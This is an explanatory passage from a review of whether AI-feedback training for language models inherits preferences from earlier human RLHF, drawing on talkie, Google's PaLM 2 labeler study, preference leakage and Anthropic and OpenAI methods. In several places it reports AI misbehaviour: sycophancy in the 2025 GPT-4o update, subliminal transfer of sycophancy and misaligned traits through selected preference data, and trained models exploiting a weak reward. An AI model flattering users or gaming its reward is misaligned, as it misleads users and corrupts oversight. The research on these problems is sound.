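The first stage bears on Sun and colleagues' claim that self-critique needs RLHF. Fränken and colleagues classify the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B as an SFT model, in contrast to Meta's RLHF assistant. If they are right, a model without RLHF wrote all the critiques and revisions. Bell and colleagues chose the Mistral model partly because it had few built-in safety restrictions, much like Anthropic's helpful-only model.

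The preference stage, by contrast, depended on a finished commercial assistant. Human preferences also entered through the constitutions, because the study aimed to compare two ways of deriving principles from what people say they want. The first method inferred ten principles from human comparisons in HelpSteer2, a public dataset. The second drew five principles from the annotators' written reasons and five from a survey of people's values.

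The two models scored almost the same on a general knowledge test, at 62.4% and 62.1%. But on 100 unsafe prompts, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of answers from the model trained on the first constitution and 11% from the other. The first constitution was mostly about style, with principles such as answering clearly and using paragraphs, and the revision prompt's standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests didn't make up for this focus on style.

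Bell and colleagues didn't include the untrained base model or an RLHF model in these tests, so their study shows that the choice of principles matters, but not how the whole procedure compares with RLHF. They also didn't test a stronger critic for comparison, so their critiques give only indirect evidence about quality.

The table below lists the models and human inputs in each experiment whose pipeline is described well enough to compare.

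| System | Starting model | Human inputs | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary | LLaMA-65b | 195 seed prompts, 16 principles, 5 examples; 910 adapted question-and-answer pairs | None |
| Dromedary-2 | LLaMA-2-70b | Principles, 6 examples, prompts, public human comparisons | Its own supervised version |
| SAMI, main runs | Mistral-7B | Requests; Claude Opus wrote the principles | None |
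| Self-rewarding model | Llama 2 70B | 3,200 replies; 1,630 grading examples selected with human rankings | The model itself |
| Duke study | Mistral-7B | 2,000 and 4,000 prompts; principles derived from human data | GPT-4.1-mini |

### Base models that have read assistants' writing

Critics can object that a recent base model isn't independent of RLHF. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted many of its answers online, and developers train new base models on text from the web. A model trained on thousands of these answers can learn a chatbot's style, including its polite refusals and numbered lists. When researchers ask that model to play an assistant or to choose the better response, it may reproduce preferences that ChatGPT learned from crowdworkers.

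DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that some web pages in the training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although they hadn't added such text deliberately. This makes the results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero harder to interpret, because it started from that base model.

The objection applies much less to the older experiments. LLaMA's web pages date from 2017 to 2020 and its Wikipedia text from mid-2022, and the training data for the Llama 2 base models ended in September 2022, all before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic also used a base model as the harmlessness labeler before that release, since the Constitutional AI paper appeared only two weeks afterward and described work already done. The training data for these base models can have included little, if any, text from earlier assistants. Dromedary's answers and Anthropic's harmlessness labels therefore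 show that base models could produce such answers and labels before assistants' writing became common on the web.

The more recent experiments are harder to interpret because the models may have learned from chatbot text. Llama 3-8B's training data runs to March 2023 and Llama 3.1's to December 2023, and Mistral hasn't published a full account of Mistral-7B's. Wen and colleagues' strongest results also come from recent models, and their method can't distinguish between what a model learned from ordinary human writing and what it learned from chatbots.

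This kind of contamination is a diffuse form of inheritance, because the text comes from many assistants and is mixed with far more human writing. To measure its effect, researchers would need to apply the same later training to two base models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included assistants' text.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

The closest thing to such an experiment is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because works from 1930 or earlier are out of copyright in the United States.

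The filtering wasn't perfect. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Such facts can get through in later introductions to old books or in misdated documents. These leaks undermine talkie as a test of forecasting, but they matter less here because a postwar editor's introduction contains no chatbot transcripts. The base model was probably trained on almost no text written by an AI assistant.

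Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on current web text, with the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Much of the remaining difference may come from errors in scanned text. In the team's experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

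Talkie's developers turned the base model into a chatbot without using modern instruction data. They fine-tuned it on requests and answers taken from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals (one from 1859), cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. This shows that a model can learn the basic form of request and answer without copying any assistant.

In the next stage, the researchers generated new prompts asking for summaries, information and longer conversations. As talkie answered them, a modern model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the answers, and the researchers used its judgments to train talkie through DPO. On separate test prompts, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, then held conversations with talkie, and the researchers fine-tuned talkie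 on the best of them. The project's model listing, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, mentions an "LLM-as-a-judge" but doesn't name the model.

The choice of judge limits what talkie can show about the need for RLHF. Its base model was almost free of assistants' influence, but its feedback came from Claude, a current commercial assistant. Claude also gave the scores that rose from 2.0 to 3.4, so the rise measures how well talkie learned to write answers that Claude rates highly. It doesn't show how much talkie would have improved with a judge that had never been trained on a chatbot's answers.

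The low starting score of 2.0 is compatible with the objection. Modern base models may follow instructions readily partly because their training data includes examples of assistants doing so. But talkie's low score could also be due to the badly scanned text it was trained on, or to its first instruction data, which came from narrow kinds of book. Researchers could help separate these explanations by training the modern twin on the same instruction data and scoring it with the same judge. Levine and colleagues compared the two only as base models.

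They acknowledge that AI feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists typical of modern websites and chatbots. Claude only judged text that talkie had written in this stage, so Claude's preferences alone were enough to push the model towards a modern style. This is unusually clear evidence of inheritance through a labeler, because the base model had so little modern writing to learn the habit from.

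*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) finds the same problem earlier in training, in the instruction data. It presents TypewriterLM, a historical model with 7.24 billion parameters, and argues that supervised fine-tuning on a modern model's answers also brings back modern language and assumptions. According to its researchers, removing modern facts from the answers isn't enough, and neither is asking a modern model to imitate an old style, because its habits remain in the choice and arrangement of words. They make the same criticism of AI feedback but cite the talkie project for it, so their paper isn't independent evidence on that point.

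Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their historical base models as the judges. That would come much closer to testing whether AI feedback can work without inheriting anything from RLHF. The judge may need to be larger than talkie, since the base model that labeled harmlessness for Anthropic had 52 billion parameters, four times as many. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were already training a model on the scale of GPT-3, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

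## What an AI labeler inherits from earlier human feedback

In the talkie project, Claude's judgments alone were enough to push a historical model towards a modern chatbot's style. Supporters of RLHF can argue from cases like this that if AI feedback works only because the labeler has already learned from crowdworkers what people like, it still depends on human comparisons collected earlier. The developer saves money because another company has already paid for those comparisons.

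This implies that labelers trained without RLHF should give clearly worse feedback. A *student*, meaning a model that learns from another model's answers or judgments, should also pick up preferences specific to that other model.

### Labelers that had no reinforcement learning

The Google study is most directly relevant to the first prediction because Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 labelers that had been instruction-tuned but never trained with reinforcement learning. In the main experiments, the largest PaLM 2 model labeled the data and the smallest was the student. The researchers repeated the procedure with human labels for the same data. People then ranked responses from the finished models and the starting model, which had only had supervised fine-tuning.

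| Comparison | Task | First model preferred | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against starting model | Summarisation | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF against starting model | Summarisation | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | Summarisation | 50% | 47% |
| RLAIF against starting model | Helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against starting model | Helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | Helpful dialogue | 52% | 50% |

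The last column shows estimates of what people would have chosen if both responses had been equally long. Without this length correction, none of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant.

For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately. They rated 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, against 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the starting model. The advantage over RLHF was significant and remained after correcting for length (91% against 78%).

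The labeler achieved this without matching human choices very closely. On new pairs of summaries, the preference model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. The gap was wider for helpfulness, at 67.8% against 76.0%. People still liked the resulting assistants equally well.

The labeler was much larger than the student, so it might simply have passed on a larger model's abilities. To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with the smallest PaLM 2 model as the labeler. Its labels matched human labels on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest model. People still preferred its student to the starting model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% with the original labeler.

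The small labeler did better still in direct RLAIF, where its own ratings served as the reward. On summarisation, people preferred this student to the starting model 74% of the time, and to the student trained with the same-size labeler 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, they preferred it to the starting model 66% of the time. In the dialogue test, the labeler and the student began as exactly the same model, so the labeler could not have passed on any human preferences that the student lacked at the start.

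These results are strong evidence against the claim that a labeler must have had RLHF to be useful. The study included no RLHF-trained labeler for comparison, so it doesn't show whether RLHF would make a labeler better. A model never trained with reinforcement learning may also still have been influenced by human preferences. Google could have chosen PaLM 2's example answers partly by people's ratings, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002.

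### What people still contributed to the Google study

The prompts and response pairs came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had built for RLHF, so RLHF models could have written some of the responses. For dialogue, Lee and colleagues used two parts of Anthropic's data, helpful-base and harmless-base, with more than 40,000 training examples each. Helpful-base matches, in name and size, the batch of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons for which Anthropic used its prompt-distilled model. If they are the same data, the helpful-base responses came from a model that had not been trained on human comparisons.

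The summaries are harder to trace. The two in a pair often came from different models, and OpenAI collected its comparisons in batches, training new models on the earlier batches as it went. So RLHF models probably wrote some of the summaries. None of this affects the direct RLAIF experiment on dialogue, which used the conversations in Anthropic's data as prompts but didn't use the response pairs.

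Human comparisons also influenced the labeler's instructions. Lee and colleagues tried short and detailed instructions, with and without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They measured how often the labeler agreed with the human labels under each version, using 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task, and then used the best version for each task. For summaries, this was a detailed version that defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, much like the guidelines companies give human annotators.

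The best instructions for summaries raised the labeler's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%. People preferred the resulting model to one trained with the simplest instructions 59% of the time, or 55% after the correction for length. Without human comparisons, a developer would have had to choose the instructions another way, such as by reading samples. But the few thousand comparisons used for testing were not used to train the labeler, and they are far fewer than the 92,000 in OpenAI's summary dataset.

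People also judged the finished models, with three raters assessing each example and about 18,000 ratings in all.

### Copying a stronger model or learning from its judgments

Outside the large laboratories, most developers who used AI feedback in 2023 got it from GPT-4, which had been trained with RLHF. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the benefit came from GPT-4's judgments and how much developers could have gotten by training their models on its answers.

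The experiments used prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to train base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the standard recipe, a base model first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model being trained, and the model learned from these choices through DPO. A second set of runs used Claude instead of GPT-4. An automated test then measured how often the critic, GPT-4 or Claude, preferred the trained model's answers to those of text-davinci-003.

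AI feedback raised this win rate by more than ten percentage points for most of the base models. But the recipe used a weak model to write the examples and a strong one to give the feedback. When Sharma and colleagues trained the base models to imitate GPT-4's answers, with no feedback stage, they performed as well as with the full recipe or better. When the same model, either GPT-4 or Claude, wrote the examples and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing.

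A simulation with 100 possible answers to a prompt, ranked from worst to best, helps explain why. A strong model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile, and a weak student's around the 40th. One copy of the student is trained to imitate the strong model, while another is trained on judgments of pairs of its own answers. The second copy improves but ends up behind the first, because it produces almost none of the best answers and training can reward only the answers it produces.

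An example can show the student an answer it would never have produced, while a judgment can only select among existing answers. So when a strong RLHF model is available, a student can learn more from its text than from its judgments, and a student that imitates the text also picks up the model's tone and habits. Sharma and colleagues warn against drawing the same conclusion about human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but a language model can usually write one answer for less than it costs to compare two.

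The results seem to conflict with Google's, where a model improved by scoring its own answers, without help from a stronger model. This could be because Google's student wrote new answers throughout training, while Sharma and colleagues used a fixed set of pairs. Google also used people as judges, while Sharma and colleagues used the same model that had given the feedback. Their choice of judge should have favoured AI feedback, since the students were tested on the same preferences they had learned from, so its poor results are more striking.

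The base model also mattered more than which model had written the response pairs. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% after training on judgments of its own responses and 68.5% on judgments of Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached only 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. The gap between the two models suggests that GPT-4's feedback partly brings out abilities the base model already has.

### GPT-4's judgments in open models

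The practice that Sharma and colleagues were criticising began with UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from a range of other models. Later that year, researchers at Hugging Face used it to build Zephyr, a chatbot based on Mistral-7B. Zephyr first imitated conversations written by GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's ratings through DPO. AI feedback looked most effective in this setup, where a weaker model writes the examples and a stronger one judges the responses. Lambert cites Zephyr as an example of how developers of open models now commonly train smaller models on data from closed commercial ones.

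Zephyr is the clearest case of inheritance. Its developers didn't need their own crowdworkers, but the preference labels reflected GPT-4's standards for a good answer.

Even in Zephyr's case, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of GPT-4's preferences came from RLHF. GPT-4 also learned from a vast amount of human writing and from demonstrations, and Google's results suggest that this kind of training can be enough to make a capable labeler. Although Zephyr certainly inherited GPT-4's preferences, it is much less clear that it needed a labeler trained with RLHF.

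### Preference leakage

Researchers can test for inheritance by checking whether a judge favours models trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy each of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

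Let $W_{ij}$ be the percentage of comparisons that the student of model $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge. The preference leakage score for two models is

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is, the average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that average. If Gemini favours its own student to the same extent, the score is 20%. A score of zero means neither judge favours its own student on balance.

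For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score over two benchmarks was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge and student were connected, using Mistral students and models from the same two companies.

| What the student learned from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Answers by an earlier student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
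| Answers by an earlier student of the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Answers by a model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| Answers by a model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of responses, through DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to AI feedback. There, the students learned first from instructions and answers written by people, then from the judge's choices between two responses. They picked up some of the judge's taste, but much less than when a student copied its text. This fits Sharma and colleagues' contrast between copying and judging, though the result comes from a single pair of judges.

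The second and third rows show that these habits persist. The original judge's preference remained nearly as strong for a student of a student, even when the second student learned from different prompts. If a commercial assistant's manner came partly from RLHF, that manner could pass through several generations of open models whose developers never used RLHF or the assistant.

Much of the bias came from style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic features but keep the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had nearly the same effect. The judges couldn't reliably tell which responses came from their own students, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote a response was right 82.4% of the time. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as math problems, and larger on tasks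 such as writing and programming.

This affects how far to trust GPT-4 as a judge of the experiments without RLHF. Three sizes of Vicuna, which was trained to imitate ChatGPT, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one where people voted. GPT-4 also preferred Vicuna to Dromedary, whose developers had avoided copying OpenAI's models. Some of Vicuna's lead over Dromedary could reflect bias in GPT-4's judgments.

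However, the score measures only differences between judges. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored close to zero as a pair, but they may have passed on either very little or similar tastes. If crowdworkers at several companies reward the same things, such as thorough answers with a friendly opening, every judge will favor those things in every student and the score will not reflect it. Preference leakage is good evidence that students inherit a model's peculiarities, but it provides little evidence about the broad human preferences at issue in the argument about RLHF.

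### Traits that pass without a visible trace

Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that a labeler asked about only one narrow quality, such as accuracy, may still pass on other traits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers tell a model that it loves owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those sequences, which never mention owls, often begins to name owls when asked about animals.

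Subliminal learning is real but may depend on the model and the fine-tuning method. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the original experiments found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of the four models tested with the standard method.

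In those experiments the biased model writes the training text, whereas an AI labeler only chooses between responses. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choices alone can pass on a bias, using copies of Qwen 2.5 7B as both student and judge. The unbiased student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers calculated how much more probable each sequence became when they told the judge in its instructions that it loved a certain animal. They labeled the sequence with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected.

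Training the student on these labels with DPO made it favour the judge's animal more than a control model did, and reversing the labels made it favour the animal less. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. Transfer was easier in this design than it would be in practice, because the researchers subtracted a neutral judge's score. This removed almost everything that influenced the judge's choices except the animal, while an ordinary labeler's choices mostly reflect other things.

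In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed this advantage by using the judge's whole score as the reward. Their students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote lists of invented words or numbers. Each judge used the same underlying model as its student, with a preference for one animal added through instructions or fine-tuning. To cancel out changes that any judge would cause, they compared each run with a matching run whose judge preferred a different animal.

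To a first approximation, one step of training changes the student's preference $B$ for the judge's animal by

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_{c} A(c)\,k(c)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $A(c)$ is the judge's score for list $c$ relative to the student's other attempts, and $k(c)$ measures how much more likely the student becomes to write that list as its preference moves towards the animal. Take two lists with $k$ values of 0.3 and 0.1. A judge that scores them $+1$ and $-1$ moves the student towards the animal by $0.2\eta$. Another judge may be just as fond of the animal but score the lists the other way round, and it moves the student away by the same amount.

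A judge's preference therefore transfers to a student only if it affects the scores in a pattern that happens to suit that student. Kim and Choi found transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of model, animals, type of list and method of giving the judge its preference. They detected none when the judge and student came from different model families. The effects were also small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the 17 combinations the animal the student named when asked did not measurably change. However, judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers did produce undesirable dispositions in some students' answers.

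Given these conditions, subliminal transfer is unlikely to explain what Zephyr learned from GPT-4, since the two models came from different families. It is a more plausible concern when the labeler and student share a base model, as they probably did in Anthropic's runs with the helpful-only labeler. If neither model has had RLHF, subliminal transfer can't pass on anything from RLHF.

Traits seem to transfer more easily between model families when a model selects whole comparisons. In logit-linear selection, researchers score the pairs in an existing preference dataset by how well they match a biased model's leanings, then train only on the highest-scoring pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subsets of a public dataset selected this way passed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to several student models.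 Other subsets passed on broader misaligned behaviour. The selected pairs appear unrelated to the trait, and random subsets of the same data had a weaker effect. A developer who uses a model only to filter human comparisons could therefore import some of that model's traits, even though people chose the preferred response in every pair.

### Biases that labelers have without RLHF

An AI labeler's faults can look like effects of its RLHF training when they have another source. The PaLM 2 labelers, for example, showed position bias although they had not been trained with reinforcement learning. When a labeler chose the same position for both orders of a pair, the largest model chose the first response 94% of the time and the smallest chose the second 99% of the time. Position bias evidently doesn't require RLHF, and its direction can differ between sizes of the same model.

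An AI labeler can also prefer longer summaries without having been trained with reinforcement learning. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters. Training on human labels raised the average to 161, and training on labels from such an AI raised it to 164. The labeler's preference may have come from human writing or from instructions to favor good coverage of the original post. A student's long answers are therefore poor evidence that its labeler had RLHF.

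It is less clear whether self-preference comes from RLHF. Lambert notes that several studies have found that language models favour their own responses over other models'. A base model might do this too, because it assigns high probability to text like its own. The large judges in the preference leakage experiments had all already been trained as assistants, so those experiments can't distinguish this explanation from one based on RLHF.

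Sycophancy is the bias people most naturally connect with human feedback, since a crowdworker may reward an answer for agreeing with them. The selection experiments show that preference data can carry sycophancy. But a written instruction created the bias in those experiments, so they don't show that a labeler acquires it from RLHF or passes it on in ordinary use.

Lambert writes that developers now train leading models extensively to act as judges, both for their own work and for customers. This training may make a current assistant a better labeler than a base model, whether or not its developers also used human comparisons.

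### A controlled test of the labeler

A direct test would compare two labelers built from the same base model, one given only supervised fine-tuning and the other given the same fine-tuning followed by RLHF. Both would label the same pairs of responses, written by a model without RLHF, and each set of labels would train a separate copy of the same student model. The Google study had no RLHF labeler, and Anthropic's 2022 runs with and without one differed in other ways too.

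Researchers comparing labelers with and without RLHF would need to put both sets of labels on the same scale, because RLHF can make a model's probabilities more extreme. They would also have to write the instructions without consulting human comparisons, or those comparisons would indirectly influence the labeler without RLHF. Ideally, the base model's training data would contain no text by earlier assistants.

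If the two students were equally good, the labeler's usefulness would not depend on RLHF, at least for those tasks. If the RLHF labeler's student was better, the gap would measure what the extra human comparisons had contributed. Equally good students could still differ in style, so researchers could train a third labeler with RLHF from crowdworkers who had an unusual taste, such as a strong preference for short answers. If its student also gave short answers, although the labeling instructions never mentioned length, researchers could trace that habit to the crowdworkers. People would need to judge the students' quality, because a model judge might favour the student whose labeler it most resembled.

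## How much human preference data developers still use

Anthropic and NVIDIA still collect human judgments of model responses, although both also train on AI feedback. OpenAI kept using human comparisons for helpfulness training when it moved much of its safety training to AI judgments. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its reasoning model Olmo 3 Think without collecting human preference data, but it used answers from a model whose developer had collected such data.

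This section covers human judgments that companies use to train a model, not those they use only to test it. Companies often describe both in the same sentence, which makes their reports hard to interpret.

### Anthropic's system cards and constitution

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on tests and risks, with each new model. In the September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company writes that it hires crowdworkers who "help improve our models through preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection almost certainly means choosing the preferred response from two or more, as in RLHF. Anthropic used the same wording in its July card for Claude Opus 5. The next card came out in November, and the blogger thezvi, reviewing it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the summary of training.

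This sentence is good evidence that Anthropic still collects human comparisons, but it gives little idea of how much they matter, because it describes the company's crowdworkers in general and includes no numbers. Anthropic could be training preference models on millions of human choices, or using a few thousand to check its AI labelers.

Anthropic has also become less specific about its methods. Its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 listed human feedback and Constitutional AI among the techniques it had used. The training summaries in the July and September 2026 cards mention neither RLHF nor AI feedback, and instead describe the aim of producing an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution.

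That constitution dates from January 2026, when Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a much longer document explaining the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic said at the time that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data: material for teaching new models what it contains, conversations in which it might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings are AI feedback, and the written responses serve much the same purpose as the revisions did in 2022.

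Anthropic still uses both human and AI feedback, as it did in its first constitutional system, but outsiders no longer know the proportions. Even if the company stopped collecting human comparisons, human feedback would still influence new Claude models indirectly, because earlier models learned partly from it and Claude now writes and ranks training data for later models.

### OpenAI's rules and specifications

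OpenAI described one way of combining the two sources in a 2024 paper by Tong Mu, Alec Helyar and colleagues, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Human safety labels can make a model too cautious or judgmental if the labelers' instructions are imprecise. The researchers therefore split the policy into short statements that a language model could check, such as whether a response judges the user. They added the results to the score from an ordinary preference model:

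$$R(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The first term comes from a preference model trained for helpfulness on human comparisons. In the second term, $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability that statement $i$ is true of the response, and $w_i$ is that statement's weight.

Suppose a user asks for help forging a prescription. The preference model gives 2.0 to a response with full instructions and −0.5 to any refusal, so training on its scores alone would teach the assistant to help with the forgery. The rules subtract 4 for giving the instructions, add 1 for a clear refusal and subtract 1 for scolding. If the grader is certain about every statement, the total scores are −2.0 for the instructions, −0.5 for a scolding refusal and 0.5 for a polite refusal.

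To set the weights, the researchers had a model write good, mediocre and unacceptable responses, so they knew the right order without human comparisons. They labeled only about 500 responses themselves, to tune the grader's instructions. On a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and needless refusals, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety feedback. The method replaced human comparisons about safety but kept those about helpfulness, as Anthropic had done in 2022.

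OpenAI went further with *deliberative alignment*, which Melody Guan and colleagues described in December 2024. They started with a reasoning model trained for helpfulness without safety data, and gave it the relevant parts of a written safety specification with each prompt. The model reasoned about the specification before answering, and a second model, also given the specification, filtered out poor answers. The researchers then removed the specification from the prompts and fine-tuned the first model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the second model scored the answers to safety prompts.

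For the safety training, people wrote the specification and OpenAI's existing models judged the responses, so no one had to write example answers or compare responses. But the researchers did not specify how much human preference data had gone into the helpful starting model, so the paper is evidence only about safety training.

OpenAI was still using people's reactions to train general behaviour in 2025. That April, it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users too much. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Although the ratings came from ordinary users and were not comparisons, the episode shows that extra human feedback can make a model worse.

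Human labels can also reflect written principles. When OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, in May 2024, it planned to use it as guidance for the people who provide data for RLHF and to find out how far models could learn from it directly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that managers and clients often decide which values annotators' labels should favour. A company that replaces its annotators with an AI labeler may give the AI the same instructions it gave them.

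### Scoring responses against a checklist

Rule-based rewards use one set of rules for many prompts, while the rubrics that spread from late 2024 usually differ from prompt to prompt. With a rubric, the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that a response meets. Lambert reproduces one set of instructions for science questions, in which a model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Essential, important and optional points get weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes get −1 or −2.

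The example below applies these weights to a tenant's question about a landlord who won't return a deposit.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the tenant to check the legal deadline | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a dated written request | 4 | Yes | No |
| Mentions free advice services for tenants | 1 | No | Yes |
| States a deadline without knowing where the tenant lives | −2 | Yes | No |
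| **Total** | | **7** | **6** |

Reinforcement learning would make Response A more likely. If the developer decides that invented deadlines deserve a larger penalty and changes the last weight to −4, Response A's score falls to 5 and Response B scores higher.

People can still contribute a lot to rubrics. Researchers write the instructions for generating them, and in the science example the model also receives a reference answer, which a person may have written. Writing separate rubrics for a whole training set is expensive even for a model, so developers often start from a general rubric for each subject, according to Lambert. He considers the benefits of rubrics well established for skills such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. In these areas, experts can often agree on what a good answer must contain.

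### Turning a constitution into a reward

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to all of Anthropic's 2026 constitution. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the document into 329 criteria, each with a definition and a scoring scale. About 60% of the criteria came from the constitution's sections on avoiding harm and being helpful. Many criteria rarely applied to the test prompts, so the experiments used 89 of the 329.

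To weight the criteria, the researchers then had each of three released models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) score a set of candidate responses on the criteria and rank the same responses using the constitution. They chose the weights that best predicted the rankings, so AI feedback replaced the human comparisons used in RLHF.

They next changed some of the weights by hand. For each prompt in a separate set, they picked the candidate with the highest total and fine-tuned the model on it. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, even on political topics left out of training. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful.

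The grader tested for sycophancy differently, because agreement with a user may be sincere. It compared the original response with new ones to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and checked whether the substance had changed. The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, although no people had ranked the responses. Penalising it by hand made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions. This supports Lambert's warning about systematic errors in AI labels, and shows that a person reading the weights can find and correct such an error without any human comparisons.

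Human input in this method consists mainly of the constitution and the decisions about which weights to change. But the experiments don't show that a developer could do without earlier human feedback. OpenAI released GPT-OSS 20B only as a finished assistant, and in each case the model to be trained also ranked the responses. Gaebler and colleagues also trained on the best of a fixed set of responses, which gives a model much less opportunity to exploit faults in the rubric than reinforcement learning does.

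### A small amount of expert feedback

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies tasks that people can judge well, but too slowly to rate every response. In its method, a weak model provides the reward during reinforcement learning. When the model being trained begins to exploit this reward, training pauses and an expert writes detailed criticism of some new responses. The weak model learns from that criticism before training resumes.

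They tried this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for research proposals in AI alignment. To see how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, they calculated

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s - s_0}{s_{\max} - s_0}$$

where $s$ is the expert's score for the trained model, $s_0$ is the score before training, and $s_{\max}$ is the score after training with the expert judging every response. That full training took on the order of 100,000 judgments. On the stories it raised the score by 39 points out of 100, so a method that recovered 35% gained about 14 points.

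| How the expert's feedback was used | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| To decide when to stop training | 8% | 39% |
| To write better grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| To fine-tune the weak judge | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Compared with the unmodified judge, giving the judge better instructions helped on the stories but not on the research plans. Judges fine-tuned on the expert's scores without the written criticism were much easier for the assistant to exploit.

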